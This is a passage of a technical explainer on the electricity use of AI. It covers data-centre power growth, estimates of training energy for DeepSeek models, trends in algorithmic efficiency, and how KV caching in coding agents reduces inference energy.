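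The IEA's estimates show electricity use growing more slowly than the calculation implies. In 2025 it rose by 50 percent at AI-focused data centres and by 17 percent at all data centres. The 17 percent figure is easy to reconcile with the calculation, because AI-focused sites use only about a third of the total. The 50 percent figure is harder to reconcile, because efficiency would have to rise by 73 percent in a year, about twice the trend, to turn 2.6-fold growth in computing into 1.5-fold growth in electricity use.

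The gap between the two figures isn't due to the different periods they cover. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025. Dividing that by the 1.4-fold gain in efficiency gives a 2.1-fold rise in power, even further from the IEA's 50 percent.

A more promising explanation is that chips draw less than their rated power, and the gap has grown. In the agent test, the GB300 drew about 940 of its 1,400 watts, or 67 percent, and the H200 drew about 540 of its 700 watts, or 77 percent. If the whole world had switched from chips like the H200 to chips like the GB300 in one year, actual power would have grown about 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The real effect must be smaller because companies kept their old chips. A single benchmark also may not represent ordinary use.

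Delays in installation may explain some of the rest, but only if the share of sold chips not yet running has grown. That is plausible in a year of rapid sales and slow grid connections. The IEA's category also leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres, whose electricity use may have grown faster.

Li and the IEA both base their figures on estimates of equipment, not electricity meter readings, so part of the gap may be error. The calculation is best taken as a guide to how fast potential demand for power is growing. Actual consumption is growing more slowly for now.

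The growth of OpenAI's computing and power capacity implies an efficiency gain of about 33 percent a year, which agrees with the trend. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI calculated the computing power partly from assumptions about hardware efficiency.

### Old chips and the rest of the site

New chips are more efficient, but the older chips keep running as before. Suppose a company starts the year with 100 units of computing that draw 100 megawatts and, growing as in the calculation above, ends it with 260 units that draw 186 megawatts. If it has kept all its old chips, the 160 new units draw only 86 megawatts. They must therefore do almost 1.9 times as much computing per watt as the old ones, even though the company's average efficiency has improved by only 40 percent.

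The old chips now do 38 percent of the computing but use 54 percent of the power. Replacing them with new ones would cut the company's power use by a quarter. The company has little reason to replace them while it can rent out an old chip for many times the cost of its electricity. It would have a much better reason if it ran out of power at its sites, because new chips could do more work on the same grid connection.

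Chips are also only part of a site's load. In Epoch AI's breakdown, GPUs take 41 percent of the power at full load. Halving the GPUs' power would cut the site's power by 29 percent if cooling needs fell in proportion and nothing else in the servers or network improved.

Better cooling can save much less energy than better chips. Eliminating all the overhead at an AI site with a yearly PUE of 1.14 would save as much as about five months of chip efficiency gains at 40 percent a year.

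Cooling matters more on the hottest days, when a site's PUE may reach 1.4. At that level, a site with a 100-megawatt grid connection can supply about 71 megawatts to its computing equipment. If better cooling lowered the peak PUE to 1.2, the site could supply about 83 megawatts. An operator short of power would probably use the extra 12 megawatts to run more chips.

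## What training efficiency saves, and where the savings go

Developers need several times less computation each year to train a language model of a given quality. Yet the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The usual explanation is that developers use the savings for larger training runs and more experiments.

### Estimating a run's electricity

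Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it read can estimate the electricity its training took:

Training energy = operations ÷ (peak operations per joule × utilisation) × equipment factor × PUE

The number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, because processing a token takes two operations per parameter and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves, which is well below 100 percent because chips often wait for data. The equipment factor accounts for the rest of the servers and the network.

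DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is a good test case because DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These two figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the chip's top speed at about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and assume that pre-training used 15 to 35 percent of it. If the chip draws 700 watts, the H100's rated power, it can do up to 2.2 trillion operations per joule. The GPUs would then have used 1.2 to 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousandth of a TWh) in pre-training.

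DeepSeek also reported how long its chips ran, which narrows the range.

| Stage of training | H800 hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At 700 watts each, the GPUs used 1.9 GWh in pre-training, which implies a utilisation of about 23 percent. All three stages together took just under 2 GWh. Other computing equipment adds 0.74 watts for every watt the GPUs use, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of an AI site. Including that equipment and a PUE of 1.14, the total is about 3.9 GWh. About 370 American households use that much in a year, at Ostrovsky's average of 29,000 Wh a day.

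The true figure could plausibly be between 3 and 5 GWh. Chips usually draw less than their rated power, but DeepSeek's site may have had more overhead than the newer site in the breakdown. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 0.31 TWh, roughly 80 times as much.

### What the chip-hours leave out

DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get a training cost of $5.6 million. The chip-hours and the cost cover only the final run, and DeepSeek states that they exclude earlier research and test runs of different designs, algorithms and data.

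The total also leaves out the training of other models that V3 learned from. In post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. This is one reason V3's own post-training took only 0.2 percent of the chip-hours.

### Using part of the network

In a conventional model, called dense, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, each of these layers uses eight experts chosen this way and a ninth that processes every token. As a result, the model uses only about 5.5 percent of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

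A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but it would also perform better, so the fair comparison is with a smaller dense model of equal quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies to estimate the saving over such a model at about a factor of two.

Coordinating the experts uses up part of the saving. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to move between them, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for this traffic. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the GPUs that hold the others also have to wait. To correct this, DeepSeek lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after every training step.

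### Training with shorter numbers

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed of those calculations. Few developers had managed this for a large model, mainly because of outliers. Engineers scale the numbers so that the largest one fits the format, so a single huge value can push all the ordinary ones towards zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group.

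Adding up the products also introduced errors, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it does this. In DeepSeek's test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached almost 2 percent. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total into a more precise format after every 128 products. It also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router, at higher precision throughout.

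DeepSeek checked the method on two smaller models. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 percent of what 16-bit training achieved, so quality barely fell. The method saves less than half the electricity because some of the work still uses longer numbers and the chips spend much of their time waiting.

### Model size, data and distillation

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model and data should grow equally. They described the loss with this formula:

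Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Computation is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of it who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens, which shrinks the second term but enlarges the third. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 100 times as much computation should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

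Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that this rule cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. The rule required no new chip or design. Developers now often train smaller models on much more text than the rule recommends. This uses more electricity in training but less for each answer, so it can reduce a model's total energy use.

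Better training text also reduces the computation needed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison by researchers who found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. Those researchers claim a factor of ten for their own dataset.

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and took 3 percent of the original's training computation. But the original had to be trained first, so training both models took 103 percent of the computation needed for the original alone. Distillation saves electricity only when the smaller model replaces one that a developer would otherwise have trained from scratch, or when it answers enough requests to save more electricity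 than its training used.

### DeepSeek's next generation

The two successors to V3 that DeepSeek released in 2026 show two different uses for better methods. The table lists the models' sizes and training data from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), along with estimates of their pre-training operations based on the same formula as before.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
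|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Training V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer operations than training V3, yet in DeepSeek's tests it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. If DeepSeek had trained only V4-Flash, better methods would have reduced the electricity it used for training. But it also trained V4-Pro, which took three times as many operations as V3. If V4-Pro's chips performed as many operations per joule as V3's, its pre-training used about 11 GWh, including overhead.

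The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts and all of post-training, which has become more complicated. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. It also adapted the model's experts to use 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

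### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly all such improvements add up, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, training data and scores on standard text-prediction tests were known. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which every parameter and token counts for more each year. The rate of that increase is their measure of algorithmic progress.

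Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold improvement a year. Over the period from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Computing budgets grew about a millionfold over the same period, and the researchers attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to the extra computation.

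The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. But the best-funded laboratories may also have the best algorithms, and the effects of funding and algorithms are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because some of the savings overlap.

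The team then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. For a lower loss, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2023 gives these savings:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (balancing model and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

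This is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012. The first two factors depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In a small training run, algorithmic progress over the same period may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

The extrapolation is the weak point. Gundlach and colleagues used fewer than 10^17 operations in their LSTM experiments and extended the results to 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times as many, so a small error in the slope would change the estimate a lot. They also tested no data improvements and nothing newer than 2023.

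If these efficiency gains depend on scale, much of the measured saving never reduced anyone's electricity use. Nobody would have trained an LSTM with 10^22 operations, so the energy it would have needed is a poor baseline. The rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers.

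The benefits of scale also give developers a reason to keep enlarging their training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer also has enough computation to use them. In that case, a laboratory that used better algorithms to shrink its runs would lose the benefit.

### Estimates from 2026

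When Ho revisited the question in February 2026, his best guess was that, including post-training, the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of the better data points is a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that took the same amount of training computation but does far better on a general knowledge test. The comparison suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

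Ho sees a problem with his own estimate of a tenfold gain per year. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would mean a millionfold gain, yet the two models' designs aren't that different. He thinks better data, including text generated by other models, explains much of the gain that design doesn't, and scale explains some of the rest.

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based only on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation.

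| Source | Yearly fall in computation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pre-training up to 2023, without data improvements |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | about 10-fold | All training, as a best guess |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | Catching up with a capability that already exists |

Matching an existing model's capabilities is much easier than reaching them first, because a later developer can copy known methods and distil existing models. Later developers can therefore catch up very quickly even as electricity use rises at the leading laboratories, which have to find the methods and train the models that others copy.

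### Where the savings go

The computation in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If performance per watt improves by 40 percent a year, the electricity for one run grows about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also finds that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This spreads the electricity over more time, so power grows more slowly, at about 2.6-fold a year. That is somewhat above the observed doubling, and shorter number formats probably explain part of the difference.

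If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory could train a model as good as last year's with about a quarter of the electricity. But the electricity used for leading training runs has more than tripled each year.

One argument is that developers use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to save electricity, because a laboratory usually has a certain number of chips for research and wants the best model it can get from them. When a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the laboratory can train a better model in the same time, and a rival that only saved the electricity would fall behind. Ostrovsky makes the same argument, saying that larger models have outweighed the savings and attracted more customers.

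The final training run is also a small part of the total. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
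| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Only OpenAI is at the frontier, and all three shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share, for example, would be about 12 percent without its video models. The shares measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the electricity because they keep chips busier than experiments do. If DeepSeek's split was similar, the research behind V3 used very roughly 17 to 41 GWh, compared with 3.9 GWh for the model itself.

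Experiments take so much computing partly because small ones do not reveal every improvement. In a review for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. One reason, according to Gundlach and colleagues, is that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory has to try it in a large one, which uses considerable electricity.

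None of this proves that efficiency raises the electricity used for training. Efficiency would have that effect only if better methods also brought in money for extra chips. Laboratories' computing budgets have grown very quickly, but success with customers could explain that growth even if cheaper training contributed nothing.

### What would count against the argument

The argument is hard to refute if any use of the freed chips counts as support. A testable version is that better methods do not reduce the electricity a laboratory uses for training and experiments. This version would be wrong if that electricity use levelled off or fell while methods kept improving and the laboratory could still get chips. It would be wrong even if the laboratory moved the freed chips to answering customers' requests and total power demand stayed the same.

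Recent evidence weakens the claim that savings go into larger final runs. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend of fivefold growth a year had continued, a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations should have appeared by then. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

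Laboratories may have trained larger models without disclosing it, or put the extra computing into experiments. Their budgets were growing fast enough for both. The best test would be to compare each laboratory's yearly electricity use for all research with its use for final training runs, but laboratories rarely disclose either figure.

### Training power in 2030

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest single training run will need 4 to 16 gigawatts at its peak in 2030, according to Epoch AI. Latitude Media reports that the largest runs took 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025 and that their power demand had historically grown 2.2-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 GPUs, by comparison, needed about 3 megawatts, including overhead.

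The lower end is close to annual doubling, since 125 MW doubled five times is 4 GW. Growth of 2.2-fold a year would give about 6.4 GW. A nine-month training run would use about 26 TWh at 4 GW and about 105 TWh at 16 GW, the latter being more than a fifth of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Longer runs will probably contribute less to the growth in training computation from now on. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to increase power about 3.6-fold a year, instead of 2.6-fold, to keep computation growing fivefold a year.

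The forecast also assumes that developers keep scaling up every year. If the largest runs did stop growing for a year after Grok 4 and then resumed growing at the old pace, power in 2030 would be about half what the trend implies, or roughly 2 to 8 GW.

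## How caching cuts the energy of inference

After a coding agent opens a file or runs a test, it calls the model again with its instructions, the whole session history and a little new material. Most of this text was in the previous call, so with caching the provider can reuse its earlier computation and process only the new part. Coding agents now get about 95 percent of their input from the cache, but caching saves a much smaller share of the electricity.

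### Prefill and decode

Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the input. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers. In each layer, the model calculates a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to measure their relevance, then adds up their values, weighted by relevance. After this step, called attention, the layer does some further arithmetic and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model selects the first token of its reply.

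Decode produces the rest of the reply one token at a time. At each step, the newest token goes through all the layers and the model chooses the next token. Because a token attends only to itself and earlier text, its keys and values don't change as the reply grows. The system stores them in the KV cache, so each step has to calculate them for only the newest token.

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. For a 20,000-token input, the chip in the earlier example must do about 4,000 trillion operations, which takes 0.8 seconds, even without counting attention. Reading the model's 100 billion parameters from memory takes only 12.5 milliseconds, and the chip can use one reading for all 20,000 tokens, so memory hardly slows it down.

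Memory limits decode because the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the effect on power: prefill draws a lot but finishes quickly, while decode draws less over many more steps.

### The size of the KV cache

The memory that each token takes up depends on the model's design:

Bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

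The 2 stands for one key and one value. Each layer of a model runs attention several times in parallel, and each parallel run is called a head. The head dimension is how many numbers a key or value contains.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. Its key-value cache therefore takes up 147,456 bytes (144 kibibytes) per token, the figure *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare workloads. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 14.7 gigabytes of cache, almost as much memory as the model's parameters.

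In Qwen3-8B, each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. Other models compress the keys and values, or keep them for only some of the text.

### Keeping results between requests

A system with prefix caching keeps the KV cache after finishing a reply, rather than deleting it, and reuses it when a later request begins with the same text. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a three-turn conversation in which the model processes 20 tokens without reuse and 8 with it.

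The widely used inference program vLLM finds matches by dividing text into blocks of 16 tokens. It calculates a short fingerprint from each block and all the text before it, so two blocks match only if they and everything before them are the same. SGLang, a rival program, stores texts in a tree that branches where they begin to differ.

vLLM grew out of PagedAttention, a method from 2023. Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, and much of it stayed empty. PagedAttention puts small blocks wherever there is room and lets several requests use the same block.

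GPU memory soon became too small for all the text worth keeping. Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot, added a shared pool of server memory and solid-state drives (SSDs). *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) gives a realistic range of 24 to 120 gibibytes of cache per GPU, while shared pools hold 0.25 to 12 tebibytes. Mooncake now carries traffic for many AI laboratories, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which presents SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's commercial service keeps prefixes on disk.

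A stored prefix helps only if the request reaches a machine that can use it. In one SemiAnalysis test, each of four GPUs held its own quarter of the cache. A session that landed on the wrong GPU had to be processed from the beginning, so the hit rate was 28.8 percent, although 96 percent was possible. Newer routing software sends a session back to the GPU that holds its history, unless that GPU is too busy.

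When memory is full, most systems discard the data they used least recently. Liu and colleagues tested 14 methods of choosing what to discard on records from two public inference services, and found that more elaborate methods rarely did much better. Most reuse comes from the next call in an active session, so recent use is a good predictor of reuse. But tokens later in a text take more arithmetic to recompute, because they attend to more text. A system that accounts for this can save more computation without raising its hit rate.

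### A session of 20 calls

Suppose an agent's first call contains 20,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000, including the model's previous reply. The twentieth call then contains 58,000 tokens, and the 20 calls together contain 780,000.

| Caching | Input tokens the model computes |
|---|---|
| None | 780,000 |
| Perfect | 58,000 |
| Perfect, except that the cache expires before call 11 | 96,000 |
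| None possible, because the first line shows the current time | 780,000 |

Perfect caching avoids processing about 93 percent of the input tokens. It cuts the arithmetic for attention by only about 90 percent, because the remaining tokens include the late ones, which attend to the most text.

One long pause before call 11 raises the session's computation by two thirds, because 38,000 of the call's 40,000 tokens can no longer come from the cache. The hit rate for the whole session is still high, at 88 percent.

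### Hit rates in practice

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of real coding agents, covering about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median Claude Code call reused 126,000 tokens, added 857 and produced 252. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) followed one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks and found a similar pattern.

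| Workload | Source | Share of input reused | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7 percent | providers' token counts |
| Claude Code, one engineer | Vartziotis and colleagues | 95.1 percent | provider's token counts |
| Agent sessions replayed on a B300 server | Quilici and colleagues | about 92 percent | benchmark |
| Inference service used mostly by agents | Liu and colleagues | up to 94 percent | possible with unlimited memory |
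| Inference service with mixed use | Liu and colleagues | up to 77 percent | possible with unlimited memory |
| Public chatbot conversations | Chen and colleagues | up to 74 percent | possible with unlimited memory |
| Research agent with parallel helpers | Chen and colleagues | up to 20 percent | possible with unlimited memory |

Long sessions reuse the most because each call repeats everything before it. The research agent makes about 40 calls per task but spreads them over about 33 separate histories, so few calls have much to reuse. Ordinary traffic can also have less reuse than tests suggest. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found that reuse at Alibaba's cloud business was common but lower than earlier studies had reported for artificial data.

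Even with a high hit rate, a lot of computation can be wasted. In the TraceLab data, the hit rate was 95.7 percent, but only 19 percent of the tokens that providers computed were new. The rest had already appeared in the conversation. A perfect cache would have raised the hit rate to about 99.2 percent and cut the number of tokens in prefill by about four fifths.

### What prevents reuse

Changing a single token prevents reuse of the cached results for everything after it (*An Internet for the KV Cache*, 2026). The order of documents matters for the same reason. In an example from *PCR* (2026), a system has processed documents 2 and 3, each after document 1, so it cannot reuse the results for either in a request that begins with document 2.

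Software between the user and the model can change how much input is read from the cache without anyone noticing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same DeepSeek model through the same provider. Codex and an agent called pi got 92 to 98 percent of their input from the cache, while Claude Code got 2 to 11 percent. The likely cause was the way the provider translated Claude Code's requests into another format.

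Pauses between calls are the main cause of cache misses in ordinary use. *TokTier* (2026) calculated from the TraceLab data that the average call reused 96 percent of its input after a gap of less than a minute, 70 percent after 5 to 15 minutes and 17 percent after more than an hour. Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes by default. An agent waiting for a program to finish usually makes its next call within that time, but a person reading the agent's answer often takes longer to reply.

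Providers could keep caches longer, but this would require much more memory. Zhu and colleagues calculated the hit rate for different expiry times and how much memory paused sessions would need compared with active ones.

| Cache expires after | Hit rate | Memory for paused sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4 percent | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94 percent | about 1.9 |
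| 1 hour | 98.6 percent | 5.07 |

Some of that memory would hold sessions nobody will resume. In one chat workload that Chen and colleagues studied, a five-minute limit lost 27 percent of the possible reuse within sessions, yet finished sessions still took up half of the memory. They propose that applications notify the storage system when a session ends. Coding agents can do this more easily than chatbots, because chatbot users stop typing without indicating that they have finished.

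The cache hit rate can collapse when memory runs short. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports a test with 128 different prefixes in which the hit rate was 68 percent when all of them fitted in memory. With room for only 56,320 tokens, about a twentieth of the total, the rate dropped to 3.6 percent because the system kept discarding prefixes just before it needed them again.

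Privacy also limits reuse between customers. A cached prompt gets a faster answer, so someone could send a guess at another person's prompt and learn from the response time whether it was right. Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, but they then have to process the same public text once per customer. For coding agents, the lost reuse should be small. In a set of software-repair tasks that Chen and colleagues examined, only 0.4 percent of reuse was between sessions.

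### Why energy falls by less

Caching doesn't shorten the reply, so the system still runs every decode step. Each step also reads the keys and values of the whole conversation, whether the system has just computed them or kept them from an earlier call.

Users served together can share each read of the parameters, but not of the KV cache, because each user has a different conversation. Suppose one chip runs Qwen3-8B for eight sessions like the one above, each with an average of 39,000 tokens. For every token of output, each session accounts for about 2 gigabytes of parameter reads and 5.8 gigabytes of reads from its own KV cache.

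*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much energy caching saves. It derives a formula for energy use from the steps of inference and fits it to measurements of 13 models on Nvidia's H100, with an average error of about 12 percent. For a typical agent request of 68,000 tokens, caching cuts the energy of prefill by 93 percent but the total by 63 percent. Reading the KV cache accounts for 86 percent of the remaining energy.

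Vartziotis and colleagues reach almost the same result with a related model. They estimate that a typical request in their engineer's sessions uses 11.5 Wh, compared with 30.1 Wh if the system recomputed everything. If reading cached text took no energy, the request would use 0.66 Wh. But they had checked their model only against requests with 500 tokens of input, and the typical request had about 154,000.

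Both models describe conventional designs, so they probably overstate the resources that the newest systems use. Some recent language models replace part of their attention with a fixed-size summary. Quilici and colleagues report that storing only the useful parts of DeepSeek V4's cache cut storage per token almost twentyfold.

Codex's speed also suggests that long contexts may take less energy than these models predict. In the TraceLab data, its median decode speed fell from about 74 tokens a second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, so each token took about a third longer with a context 15 times as long. But this is weak evidence about energy, because OpenAI may run fewer sessions at once on each chip when contexts are long, to keep them fast.

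### Measured joules

Direct measurements of the saving are rare. Shewale and colleagues measured an H100's power while it ran a 7-billion-parameter model, with 92 percent of the input cached. Energy per request fell from 443 to 337 joules with vLLM and from 496 to 399 with Nvidia's own program, savings of 24 and 20 percent. (They also quote 31 percent for vLLM, but that figure divides the saving by the lower number.)

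These results probably understate the saving for agents. The chip handled one request at a time, which makes decode unusually wasteful, and the shared prefix had only 8,192 tokens, whereas prefill takes a larger share of the energy when the input is longer. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of context length with a 30-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's small GB10 system. Without caching, the part of the energy that grows with the square of the context length came to about 830 joules at 32,672 tokens. With caching, energy grew roughly linearly with context length, and a context of the same length added about 75 joules.

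Artificial Analysis measures power on much larger systems and allows caching, but doesn't publish a matching test without caching. SemiAnalysis was still collecting power data in August 2026.

Prices suggest a larger saving. Zhu and colleagues list Anthropic's June 2026 prices for its Opus models, per million tokens, as $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for input written to the cache, $0.50 for input read from it and $25 for output. If each of the 20 calls in the example produces 400 tokens, the session costs $4.10 without caching and $0.92 with it.

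| Evidence | Reading avoided | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Measured joules, vLLM | 92 percent of input | 24 percent |
| Measured joules, Nvidia's program | 92 percent of input | 20 percent |
| Energy model, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues | 93 percent of prefill energy | 63 percent |
| Energy model, Vartziotis and colleagues | 99 percent of input | 62 percent |
| List prices, example session | 93 percent of input | 77 percent |

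Only the first two rows measure electricity. The last row shows how much money a customer saves. A provider may set the discount to attract customers who run agents or to free scarce chips, so a 90 percent discount on cached input doesn't mean that cached input takes 90 percent less energy.

### Holding and moving stored results

Keeping a cache also takes energy. In the vLLM test, caching saved 106 joules per request. The 8,192-token prefix takes up about 0.47 gigabytes for that model, according to the formula for cache size. If server memory draws 0.1 watts per gigabyte, which is an assumption, holding the prefix for more than about 38 minutes takes more energy than deleting and recomputing it. However, memory draws much of its power even when empty, so deleting old entries saves electricity mainly if the operator can then install less memory.

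Moving a cache from server memory to the GPU is usually worthwhile for long texts. In one case from Quilici and colleagues, loading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took 2.5 seconds. SSDs are cheaper but much slower. The systems in *HBF Sucks?* read 55 to 219 gigabytes a second from SSDs and 3,000 from an H100's memory.

A GPU that waits for data still draws power. *Tutti* (2026) found that GPUs could be idle more than 70 percent of the time while loading cached results from SSDs, and that reusing those results could take longer than recomputing them. *Characterizing Predictability-Latency Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (2026) likewise found that, for short texts, loading stored results can take longer than recomputing them. Whether to reuse or recompute therefore depends on the length of the text and where its cache is stored, and a system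 that reuses cached results whenever it can may waste energy.

### Does cheap reuse make long sessions affordable?

At list prices, the sessions in the TraceLab data cost about $40,400 in total, or $9.70 each on average. Cached input made up 59.5 percent of the total, even at a tenth of the normal price. At full price for that input, the sessions would have cost about $257,000, or $60 each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* gives a smaller but more direct comparison, in which the same job cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Failed caching accounts for a factor of about nine in that difference.

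Caching also saves time. If recomputing 32,000 tokens takes 2.5 seconds, an agent that had to recompute a history several times as long before every call would be tediously slow, even for a customer who didn't mind the price.

These figures make it likely that today's long sessions depend on caching, but they don't show that agents in general do. If every call had to reprocess the full history, developers would design agents differently. An agent could summarise its work more often or begin each task afresh. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty history would have cut the energy use of their engineer's sessions by about 60 percent, though the agent might then have had to look up some things again. The sixfold rise in cost is therefore an upper limit on how much more developers would have paid for the same work.

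The energy models imply that caching would increase total electricity use only if it led people to run more than about 2.7 times as many requests of the same kind. Records of tokens and cache hit rates cannot show whether it did, because they include no users without caching for comparison.

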